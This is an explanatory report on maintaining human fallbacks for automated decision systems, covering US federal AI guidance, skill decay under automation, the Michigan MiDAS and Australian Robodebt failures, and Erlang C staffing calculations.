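# Keeping a human fallback working for as long as an automated system is in use

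## What a human fallback is and what official guidance asks of it

A human fallback is the people, procedures and tools that take over or put things right when an automated system fails, makes an error or cannot serve someone. A case in Michigan shows why organisations need one. Software that looked for fraud in unemployment insurance wrongly flagged claims as fraudulent. People whose files were complicated or contained a small discrepancy lost wages and tax refunds, with no chance to explain and no review by a person. In 2022 the White House cited a Detroit newspaper's report on a lawsuit over the case when it set out what the public should be able to expect from automated systems.

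A claimant in that position needs someone to open the file, find out why the software raised the flag, decide that the flag was wrong, and get the money back. A phone line doesn't help the claimant if its staff can see the flag but can't remove it.

### Three jobs, and a role that resembles them

Besides correcting wrong decisions, a human fallback takes over when the system stops. The White House gives the example of a building manager who opens the door when the card reader fails. In that case, the system hasn't made a decision to dispute. The fallback works if someone is on hand who can do the system's job without it.

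Human review is a person's reconsideration of a decision that an automated system made or shaped. It applies when the system is running but someone rejects its answer. Many US election offices, for example, use software to compare the signature on a mail-in ballot with the one on file. The software is less likely to work for voters with disabilities, with short or hyphenated names, or with a changed name. By the White House's count, at least 24 states had laws in 2022 that let such voters correct the ballot and have it counted.

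Some people also need a fallback because they cannot or will not use the system at all. Colorado required applicants for unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone and offered no readily available human alternative. Even if the software worked as its designers intended, applicants without a smartphone never got far enough to receive a decision that a reviewer could reconsider.

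A deployer (the organisation that uses an automated system in its work, as distinct from the one that built it) can do one of these jobs well and neglect the others. For example, an appeals office that answers letters within a few weeks can't help someone locked out of a building in time.

A fallback is also different from an approver, a person who signs off every output before it takes effect. Approval may be a good safeguard, but it does none of the three jobs of a fallback. When the system stops, the approver has nothing to approve. When someone contests a decision, the approver has already agreed with it. And when a person can't use the system, there is no output for the approver to review. The same employee could fill both roles, but only if the deployer gives them the time and means to work without the system.

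### What the Blueprint asks

The clearest official statement of the duty is the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the White House's set of principles that cites the Michigan and Colorado cases. Under it, people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a person, where appropriate. They should also get timely human consideration and a remedy if the system fails, makes an error, or affects them in a way they want to contest. They reach that help through escalation, which means passing a case from the automated system to a person. The Blueprint then sets out seven requirements for the fallback.

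The more an automated system can affect someone's rights, opportunities or access to services, the more human capacity should be available as a fallback. The White House gives staffing as an example of that capacity. A benefits agency should therefore have more human capacity than a shop whose chatbot recommends shoes.

The fallback should be accessible, which means easy to find and use, whether in person, on paper or by phone. The deployer should test this with people who have trouble with the automated system, because they are the most likely to need a person. A "talk to us" button inside an app is not accessible to anyone who can't open the app. The fallback should also be convenient, which means not unreasonably burdensome compared with the automated equivalent. If the online form takes ten minutes and the phone line takes an afternoon, the phone line is accessible but not convenient.

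To meet the equity requirement, the deployer should check that the fallback's outcomes are equitable compared with those of the automated system, and that underserved communities can reach it. People also make mistakes and have biases, and the White House concedes that a human alternative "will not always have the right answer".

The fallback should be timely, which means that review has to finish in time as well as start in time. What counts as timely depends on the system. For time-critical systems, help should be available immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurs. The guidance counts systems that can withhold wages or impose immediate financial penalties as time-critical, so the Michigan software would qualify. The review system should also be "staffed and regularly assessed". Staffing requires somebody on duty with time for the case, so a published appeals policy and phone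 number aren't enough. Assessment requires the deployer to keep checking whether its staff can keep up, even if there were enough of them at launch.

For the fallback to be effective, an organisation whose reviewer overrules a decision should enter the new decision throughout the automated system, undo the consequences of the old one, and put safeguards in place against the same error. In Michigan that would have meant clearing the flag, returning the wages and tax refunds, and fixing whatever raised the flag. If the organisation only cleared the flag, the claimant would not get the money back, and the same fault would affect the next claimant.

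Last, the fallback should be maintained. In the Blueprint, the White House asks deployers to support it for "as long as the relevant automated system continues to be in use". Under this rule, a system that has run well for five years needs its fallback as much as one that went live last week. That is more demanding than a common-sense plan for introducing new software, which would keep the old staff only until the software had proved itself.

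Besides the seven requirements, the White House asks for recurring training against automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. It also asks for public reporting on how the fallback performs.

The Blueprint's expectations were never binding. The White House offered them as a starting point for later technical standards. When the government wrote rules for its own agencies in 2024, it only encouraged those agencies to draw on the Blueprint. The text is now on an archived website, labelled as historical material "frozen in time". It sets no numerical requirements, such as a ratio of staff to cases or a maximum wait.

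### What federal agencies must do

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, has issued two memoranda on agency use of AI. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler (2025), a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, calls them "intermediate instruments", the tools that turn high-level principles into structures and procedures. The first, M-24-10 (*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, March 2024), turned much of the Blueprint's language into requirements. The current one, M-25-21 (*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, April 2025), "rescinds and replaces" it.

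| | Blueprint (2022) | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Force | Voluntary | Binding on federal agencies; rescinded | Binding on federal agencies |
| Human review of a contested decision | Yes, through fallback and escalation | Yes, through a "fallback and escalation system", where practicable | Yes, with a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Opting out in favour of a person | Yes, where appropriate | Yes, where practicable, with exceptions | Not among the minimum practices |
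| Operator training | Recurring, covers automation bias | Periodic, covers automation bias | Periodic, does not name automation bias |
| Staffing level | More for higher stakes, no figure | None | None |

One of the exceptions in M-24-10 is worth a pause. Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out where the AI served solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud, which is the use that went wrong in Michigan. The duty to provide human review had no such exception. (Neither memorandum governs a state agency's own programmes, so Michigan would have fallen outside both.)

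M-25-21 applies its safeguards to "high-impact" AI, which OMB defines as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for these uses. Before launch, they must test the system and write an impact assessment. Afterwards, they must monitor it, train its operators periodically, provide human oversight, give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. The oversight must include a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". Agencies must safely discontinue high-impact AI that does not comply.

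Of the three jobs, these practices cover human review reasonably well. They have largely dropped service for people who can't or won't use the system. The only opt-out left in the risk-management practices is a conditional one for people who deal with AI in a pilot programme. The practices don't plainly mention taking over when the system stops. A fail-safe doesn't fill that gap, because it can stop a faulty fraud detector from raising flags but can't process the claims that pile up. The order to discontinue non-compliant AI leaves the same gap. An agency can only switch a system off safely if somebody can still do the work, and no minimum practice tells agencies to keep enough people for that.

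OMB also leaves a good deal outside the minimum practices:

- Pilot programmes of limited scale and duration are exempt once the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency should still apply the practices where practicable.
- Elements of the Intelligence Community are exempt, and AI inside national security systems is outside the memorandum altogether.
- The definition of AI leaves out systems that run only on rules written by people. A benefits system that flagged fraud by fixed rules alone would escape, however many claimants it hurt.
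- A chief AI officer may waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days.

M-25-21 appears to stand unamended. A later memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, concerns the purchase of language models, as MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* explains. The interpretation of "principal basis" has changed, however. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued advice on AI that helps evaluate job applicants. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM said the output generally isn't a principal basis for the decision when an official independently reviews the data and the logic and then adopts the AI-assisted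 work. OPM added that human oversight alone does not qualify for the exemption; the official's independent review must supply the justification for the decision.

The guidance confuses an approver with a fallback. If a careful official approves the output, the use no longer counts as high-impact, and the duty under M-25-21 to offer human review and appeal no longer applies. (Other laws may still give a rejected applicant some recourse.) The argument holds if the official reviews the evidence afresh. If the official mostly agrees with the software, the applicant gets no meaningful approval and has no right under M-25-21 to a second look. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that such a tool will "pretty logically" have a big influence on who gets hired. Friedler raised a more basic objection in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI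 use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. She said that most such systems combine software with a human process, and that it is much easier to say whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is a principal basis for one.

### What agencies reported after the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices or stop using the AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses that agencies listed as deployed in their 2025 inventories lacked some of the required risk information. Those inventories predate the deadline, so the figure doesn't show whether agencies met it.

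FedScoop then asked 28 agencies how they had done and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. Labor reported full compliance. The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had no information about an appeal process. Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no update and gave no answer.

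Hardly any agency used a waiver, but several reclassified systems instead. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that a records management system was not high-impact after all, and the Department of Energy decided the same about two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Some of these changes look reasonable, since a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision or action. But reclassifying is also easier than using a waiver. A waiver requires a risk assessment and yearly recertification, and agencies report each one to OMB. Reclassifying requires a written note to the agency's own chief AI officer, which OMB sees on request. Agencies are supposed to publish a summary and justification in either case.

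Several entries in the AI inventory that Homeland Security updated in July bear on the human fallback, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The department listed an appeal process as not applicable for a high-impact airport screening tool that went live in June. It also moved a licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in progress". FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* reports that the department has since revised its own AI policy to let its chief AI officer waive any requirement, provided the waiver is consistent with government-wide policy. That condition should keep the M-25-21 practices in force, though critics doubt that it will restrain anyone.

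All of this information is self-reported. A completed "appeal process" field shows that a process exists on paper, but not whether anyone responds to appeals.

### The working parts

Someone can answer the phone and help only if several things are in place at once. The claimant needs a way to reach a person. The deployer needs enough staff with the skills to do the work and the authority and information to act on what they find. It also needs tests that show whether the arrangement works, and money to keep all of it going. M-25-21 covers the claimant's access to a person and some of the staff's skills. The impact assessment has to list the AI's direct costs and any expected savings, but OMB does not ask agencies to estimate the cost of the staff they would need if the AI failed.

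A surplus of one part of a fallback can't make up for the lack of another. Without a route to them, as in Colorado, even the best-trained caseworkers never hear from the people they could help, and a manager could easily take the lack of calls as a sign that nobody needs them. If there is a route but too few staff, the claimant waits in a queue while the wages stay withheld. Staff who have lost the skill to decide a case themselves will answer promptly but repeat the system's conclusion.

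A human fallback can fail because staff lack the authority to override the system, even when everything else is in place. The White House describes a patient whom a hospital wrongly denied pain medication because its software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she found the explanation, doctors who were qualified to prescribe were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief. A fallback can also fail when staff lack information. A reviewer who sees a fraud flag but not the records behind it can only trust the flag or guess.

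Tests matter because most of these defects are dormant faults, which stay hidden in a standby process until somebody uses or tests it. Examples are an expired password or a phone number that no longer works. A deployer that never tests will find such faults during an outage, while the public is waiting. Every other part of the fallback depends on funding, and a loss of funding is the hardest to notice. If a deployer stops paying for training or leaves a caseworker's post empty, there is no visible effect that week because the automated system is still handling the cases.

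## Why the human process weakens while the automation works

Staff get practice at taking over each time the automation fails. If it fails every week, they stay good at it, but if it fails once in three years, some of them will never have done it. So the more reliable the automation is, the less anyone uses the fallback, and most parts of a fallback get worse without use.

The standard account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her five-page paper reports no new experiments and argues from other people's studies. Some of its arguments apply to a benefits office better than others.

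### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argues that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove them. But designers make errors too, and the operator has to deal with the results. Designers also leave the operator every task they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and perhaps little support for doing them.

Those tasks are essentially watching the system and taking over when it malfunctions. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. An operator in that state can't easily tell whether a swing in the readings comes from the fault or from their own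 correction. Taking over also requires more skill than usual because something has probably gone wrong with the process.

Diagnosing a fault also requires knowledge. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practical exercises could replace this. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The argument applies almost unchanged to offices, where a caseworker who has only ever seen the software's conclusions has had no chance to learn how to reach one.

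The operator also needs to know what is happening now. In manual plants, operators came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before they took control. Someone who takes over suddenly has little information to act on. This matters a great deal for a call-centre agent who receives an angry customer halfway through a conversation with a chatbot, and less for a reviewer who has a week to decide an appeal.

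Citing studies of vigilance, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour when monitoring a source where little happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm breaks. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

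Monitoring has a deeper problem, which also affects the approvers whom US federal guidance relies on. An organisation installs a system because it decides faster or better than a person, then asks a person to check its decisions. That person can't repeat the computer's reasoning in real time and can at best judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the organisation automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, it's unclear why that same judgement should settle which decisions to accept.

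Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely have to intervene. Where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of practice in their ordinary work.

### Whether the argument still holds

Later authors have mostly agreed with Bainbridge. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields that depend on technology to identify where the ironies persisted. Barry Strauch, who had worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, compared her predictions with accidents in a 2017 paper also titled *Ironies of Automation*. In one of his cases, a ship's officer couldn't explain the turns an automated navigation system was making, so he took manual control. He steered the ship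 into wider and wider swings, much as Bainbridge had described, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured.

Accidents are weak evidence for her point about lost practice. The investigators blamed the captain's settings and poor training on the navigation system, neither of which is the same as a faded skill. A collection of accidents also leaves out the times when someone took over successfully.

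Strauch adds that automation can hide a weakness that was there from the start. In 1994 a passenger plane crashed on its approach to Columbus, Ohio. Its captain had failed two flight examinations, partly because he had trouble with instrument approaches, before passing on second attempts. A colleague said he usually let the autopilot fly such approaches. On the night of the crash the autopilot held the flight path correctly, but the captain still had to control the airspeed, and in cloud and snow he let it fall too low. A deployer can likewise miss weaknesses in its reviewers if it judges them by results while the software is running.

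*De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) applies the same argument to designers who use AI tools, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little direction. Users have to approve so many of an agent's requests that they stop paying close attention. They also have far more to check than a plant operator had, because an agent produces plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can review them. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Their article is a position paper, and some of the evidence on agents comes from developers describing their own experience.

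A more direct measurement comes from a study of colonoscopy clinics. After the clinics introduced AI to help find growths, the detection rate in procedures done without the AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Gan and Gan (2026), who discuss the study in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that it was observational, so changes in effort or in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

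### Four paths of decline

Bainbridge focused mainly on the individual operator. A fallback can also decline because of how an organisation divides up work, replaces staff and sets its budget.

The human process can weaken because caseworkers have too few cases to practise on. Suppose that 20 caseworkers decide 1,000 cases a week, or 50 each, and software then takes 900 of them. If all 20 stay, each now decides five a week. A kind of case that makes up one in 500 used to reach each caseworker about every ten weeks. If the software takes 90% of these cases too, each caseworker now sees one about every two years. The office could instead keep only two caseworkers, who would still decide 50 cases a week each and stay in practice. But when the software stops, those two would have to do the work of 20. To keep more people in practice, the office has to send them cases that the software could have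 handled.

The human process can also weaken because the cases left for people are usually harder than the old average, since software tends to take the routine ones. Suppose that 80 of every 100 cases take five minutes each and the other 20 take half an hour, for an average of ten minutes. If the software takes all the easy cases, the average rises to 30 minutes. The number of cases falls by 80%, but the work falls by only 40%. A manager who cuts staff in proportion to the number of cases will have a third of the people needed.

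Those figures are invented, and Bainbridge doesn't measure how much harder the remaining work becomes. A deployer would have to measure this by comparing its own handling times for the same kinds of case before and after automation. Automation can also make the remaining work easier. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites work by the economists Autor and Thompson, who found that automation raises the expertise a job demands only if it removes the less expert parts. Software that did the hardest calculations and left people to collect documents would make their work easier, but it would also leave them less able to do the calculations when the software failed.

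Knowledge is also lost when people leave. An experienced caseworker may know that a certain employer reports wages by the quarter, so its figures never match the weekly wages that claimants report. Nobody wrote this down, because colleagues picked it up while working on cases together. When the caseworker retires, a successor who handles few such cases has no way to pick it up. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes the same loss among junior staff in product development, who no longer do the work that builds judgement. A deployer can keep every post filled and still lose the ability to do the job, without noticing until a new kind of problem comes up.

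Budget decisions are the fourth way the human process weakens. Cutting a post saves money this year, but the harm appears only at the next failure, perhaps years later and under another manager. Even an organisation that plans ahead can let skills decline. Gan and Gan modelled one that foresees the loss of skill, pays for all the harm its errors cause, and chooses how much human practice and training to fund. Its people check work alongside an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. The better the checker, the fewer extra errors a skilled person catches while it is running, so each hour of practice is worth less.

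| Automated checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from simulating a failure after a long spell without one, and they depend on the numbers Gan and Gan chose. They show that the decline can follow from sensible decisions. The organisation with the best checker catches almost every error for years, does no routine practice, and then misses nearly four errors in five when the checker fails. It closes most of the gap within ten periods because it starts rebuilding skill at once. A deployer without trainers or old case files couldn't do that.

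An organisation has less incentive to maintain human skill when somebody else bears the harm. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it, and catches 23% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 50%. A benefits agency is often in that position, since the claimant goes without wages.

The four paths reinforce one another. As fewer cases reach people, posts look idle and managers cut them. Experienced staff leave and take their knowledge with them. Those who remain get the hard cases with less help and less practice, so they take longer and make more mistakes. The monthly figures then show people as slower and more expensive than the software, even though the two are no longer doing comparable work. A manager who takes those figures at face value has a reason to automate more and cut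 more posts.

### MiDAS: what Michigan removed

Public agencies in Michigan and Australia removed much of their human checking when they introduced the automation. The two cases are therefore good evidence of what happens when checking is missing, but poor evidence of how quickly it weakens.

The Michigan software that the White House cited, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), went live in October 2013. Before that, staff decided whether a claimant had committed fraud, and they were reluctant to find fraud because they saw the finding as too punitive. CSG, a consultancy, advised the agency to reverse this culture. But it also advised that the software should only recommend decisions and that an examiner should review them, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. The agency went further and set out to automate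 as many steps as possible, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). A state report described a system designed to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

MiDAS looked for mismatches between the wages an employer had paid and the benefits a worker had claimed. When it found one, it sent the worker a questionnaire. If the worker didn't answer within 10 or 14 days, MiDAS made a finding of fraud by default. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the worker had said that the error was unintentional. MiDAS then issued the notices, added a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, and started collecting the money.

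Patti Jo Cahoo's case shows how little difference a person's involvement could make. An examiner opened a fraud file on her in May 2014, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to an online account that she no longer had much reason to check. A year later, because she hadn't replied, the agency used MiDAS to rule that she had committed fraud. It demanded $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties.

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, 22 months after launch, when staff told the director that the system was finding fraud too often. By then a backlog of cases was waiting for the judges who heard appeals. The agency pulled back 8,500 of those cases for its own staff to review. Of the first 7,328, they upheld 582 as fraud, or about 8% (FOX 17, 2015).

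A fuller review took until 2017. The State of Michigan says that fraud allegations from the MiDAS period involved 49,910 people. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of the cases that nobody had appealed, and reviewers reversed 85% of those, or about 34,000 findings. An earlier batch of more than 20,000 had an error rate of 93% (Associated Press, 2017). The number of wrongly accused people is smaller than the number of reversed findings because one person could have several cases. Some claimants had also misreported their wages without meaning to deceive anyone. Compensation took much longer than the review. A class action reached the Michigan Supreme Court in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), and about 3,000 people won a $20 million settlement that a court approved in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System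 Finally Settled*).

### How much of the harm was the rule's fault

The best evidence that the lack of human involvement did not cause the whole disaster comes from cases that the computer flagged but staff helped handle. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). That rate is much lower than the rate for computer-only cases, so staff may have prevented some errors. But the agency didn't assign cases to staff at random, and the two groups may have differed from the start.

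In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who earned all their pay in March seemed to have been working in January, when they were truthfully claiming benefits. The rule was faulty, so staff who applied it got the same wrong answer as the computer. These reversals make up about 34% of all the cases reviewed. In about another 13% of cases, the reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new, found information that had arrived after the decision, or saw that there had been no overpayment. An attentive reviewer with time to make a phone call could have caught most of the errors in this second group.

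For these cases, the rule did more than twice as much damage as the missing review. The same split may not hold for the computer-only cases, where nobody had looked at the file. The two causes are also hard to separate fully, because the people who review files are the ones who notice that a rule is bad. A policy lawyer at the agency testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic, to no effect, according to a later ruling of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The head of the overpayment collection unit said she had no power to stop collection.

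### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Under a scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the welfare department compared the income that recipients had reported each fortnight with yearly figures from the tax office. Officers had previously investigated a selection of the mismatches, about 20,000 a year, and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt moved that work to the recipients, who had to explain the mismatch, mostly online. If they didn't, the department spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and used those averages to calculate a debt. A person who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including those in which they had correctly reported no income.

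In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised refunds. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* and said the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from some 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, didn't report until July 2023.

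The averaging rule was at fault here too, and officers who applied it would have produced the same false debts. But under the old procedure, an officer who obtained the payslips had no need to average. The procedure also limited the damage, because staff who can investigate 20,000 cases a year can't send out hundreds of thousands of false debts before somebody asks questions.

### When the decline would be harmless

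A defender of automation can accept all of this and still say that it doesn't matter, because a weak response to failures may be acceptable if the software hardly ever fails.

The human process can weaken without increasing total harm if the number of failures falls by a larger factor than the average harm of each one rises. Suppose better software cuts failures from ten a year to one, but staff are so out of practice that each failure does five times as much harm. The total harm in a year falls by half. If each failure instead does 20 times as much harm, the total doubles.

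Gan and Gan's model supports the defender on this point. Over a long run that includes failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the worst checker misses 15.0%, even though the first misses more during the failures themselves (41.3% against 23.0%). But these results depend on the assumption that errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker is working. A software update could both disable the checker and introduce new errors. On these figures, and with staff skills unchanged, the best checker loses its advantage once about 40% of all errors arrive while it is down.

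An average also doesn't show who is harmed, since a claimant whose case comes up during the failure gets no benefit from the good years before it. A deployer might therefore set a minimum standard for performance during a failure, even if that costs more than it saves on average. In the model, requiring at least half of all errors to be caught during any failure adds nothing to the costs of the organisations with the two weaker checkers, and about 15% to the costs of the one with the best checker.

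A weak human reserve does little harm in some services. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and Gan and Gan likewise say that the necessary reserve can be small or zero if the organisation can safely delay the decision or suspend the service. This is true of a shop's shoe recommendations, which the shop can switch off for a week, but not of unemployment payments.

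A deployer can't tell whether the condition holds for a particular system by counting outages alone. Outage counts don't show how well staff would cope, and they miss failures in which the software keeps running but gives wrong answers. MiDAS, for example, kept issuing decisions throughout, and the agency's director testified that, apart from a hiccup here and there, it did what the agency thought it was supposed to do.

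## Staffing for everyday demand

Even while the software works well, some cases go to a person every day, and a deployer needs enough staff for those before it plans for an outage. The number of staff depends on how many cases arrive, how long each one takes, and how long the people seeking help can wait. The deployer's own design choices largely determine who gets through to staff, and therefore how many cases arrive.

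### How cases reach a person

Some cases reach a person because the software passes them on. Many systems give each answer a confidence score, and the deployer chooses a threshold below which the case goes to staff. Suppose a chatbot holds 600 conversations an hour and 10% score below the threshold, so staff receive 60 cases an hour. If the deployer lowers the threshold until only 1% score below it, staff receive six. Customers have the same problems as before, but each hour 54 of them now get an answer that used to count as too doubtful to send.

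A confidence threshold works only if the software tends to give wrong answers low scores, because a wrong answer with a high score never reaches a person. Michigan's MiDAS was worse because it treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud instead of as a reason to pass the case to a person. A deployer can also escalate cases based on elapsed time. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* describes a Salesforce product that companies can set to offer customers a person after a fixed period without a resolution.

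Other cases reach staff because the user asks for a person, and more users ask when it is easy to do so. A Washington State rule for telephone companies requires an automated line to offer a live representative, or transfer the caller to one, within the first 60 seconds of the recorded message. If a company put the same option at the end of a five-minute menu, fewer of its callers would choose it.

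Appeals arrive some time after the decision, because a claimant has to receive it, work out that it is wrong and write in. A new rule that refuses twice as many applicants in March may not add to the appeals staff's work until May. Appeals also take longer to handle than phone requests. If 40 appeals a week take three hours each, they use 120 hours of staff time, as much as 1,440 phone requests of five minutes each.

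Monitoring also creates work. If refusals double overnight in one county, for example, the person or program watching the results raises an alarm, and staff have to review a batch of files that nobody has complained about. A deployer should count the cases and the handling time for each of these routes separately, because a single average for "cases per week" would hide that a few appeals can take more staff time than hundreds of calls.

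A hidden or broken route to a person makes demand look low. Suppose 60 people an hour want to reach a person, but the option is so deep in the menus that nine in ten give up. Staff receive six requests an hour and answer nearly all of them promptly, so the manager sees short waits and staff with little to do. Then a new law requires the company to show the option on the first screen, and all 60 requests arrive. Three staff who spend ten minutes on each request can handle 18 an hour, so about 40 people are still waiting after the first hour, and the queue keeps growing.

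To measure the real demand for human help, a deployer also has to count the people who asked for a person but dropped out, and those who soon came back with the same problem. A rule proposed by New York City would require businesses to count interactions with customers who had already used the system in the preceding 72 hours, according to *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a blog post from Chatbots Behaving Badly. Some of those customers will have a new question, but a high count is a good reason to suspect that the first contact didn't work.

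The vendor's prices can also affect escalation. PYMNTS reports that Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This makes it cheaper for a company to hand a customer over to a human, but Zendesk loses a fee each time, so the company may not want to let the vendor set the escalation threshold.

### How many people have to be on duty

Offered load is the number of cases that arrive per hour multiplied by the handling time in hours. It equals the number of staff who would be busy if nobody ever waited. For example, 60 cases an hour at ten minutes (a sixth of an hour) each give an offered load of 10.

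Ten staff would not be enough for this, because requests don't arrive neatly spaced at one a minute. Several come together and form a queue. Then there is a lull, and staff can't use the idle minutes to answer calls that came in earlier. With exactly ten staff, the queue would tend to grow without limit. The deployer needs some people to spare, and the usual way to work out how many is the Erlang C formula, which the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang published in 1917 for telephone exchanges. It gives the chance that a new request has to wait:

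$$C = \frac{\dfrac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-A}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{A^k}{k!}+\dfrac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-A}}$$

N is the number of staff on duty, and A is the offered load, which must be smaller than N. k is the number of busy staff, from 0 to N − 1. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to that number, so 3! is 6 (and 0! counts as 1). The sum in the denominator covers the cases when at least one person is free. The other term in the denominator, which is also the numerator, covers the cases when everyone is busy.

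Most callers don't mind a short wait, so the chance of waiting longer than some limit is more useful:

$$P(W>t) = C\, e^{-(N-A)\,t/h}$$

Here W is the waiting time, t is the limit, h is the average handling time in the same units as t, and e is about 2.718. Each extra person on duty lowers the chance of a wait longer than t. For the same offered load, longer calls raise that chance because each busy person takes longer to come free.

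In the small case, six requests an hour at ten minutes each make an offered load of 1. With three staff, the sum is 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5, and the other term is (1/6) × (3/2) = 0.25. The chance of waiting is therefore 0.25 / 2.75, or 9.1%. For a limit of three minutes, the second formula multiplies this by e to the power of −0.6, which is 0.549. This gives a 5.0% chance of waiting longer than three minutes, so staff answer 95.0% of requests within the limit.

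The table gives the smallest team that reaches 95% within three minutes in three situations.

| Requests per hour | Handling time | Offered load | Staff needed | Answered within three minutes | With one person missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 10 minutes | 10 | 15 | 97.7% | 94.8% |
| 6 | 10 minutes | 1 | 3 | 95.0% | 75.3% |
| 6 | 20 minutes | 2 | 5 | 96.2% | 87.1% |

Suppose a company takes 60 requests an hour with 15 staff, then installs a chatbot that handles nine-tenths of them. It still needs three staff, rather than the one and a half that a proportional cut would leave, because a small team is less likely to have someone free when two or three requests arrive together. If the remaining requests are also harder and take twice as long, it needs five, which is a third of the original staff for a tenth of the requests.

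A small team also suffers more when someone is missing. If one person calls in sick, a company with a team of 15 narrowly misses its standard, but with a team of three, a quarter of the callers wait too long.

### Where the formula stops working

Erlang C holds only under certain conditions, and a real fallback breaks each of them to some degree. Requests must arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate. Handling times must follow a particular pattern, with many short cases and a few very long ones. Anyone on duty must be able to take any case, and the formula assumes that nobody hangs up while waiting.

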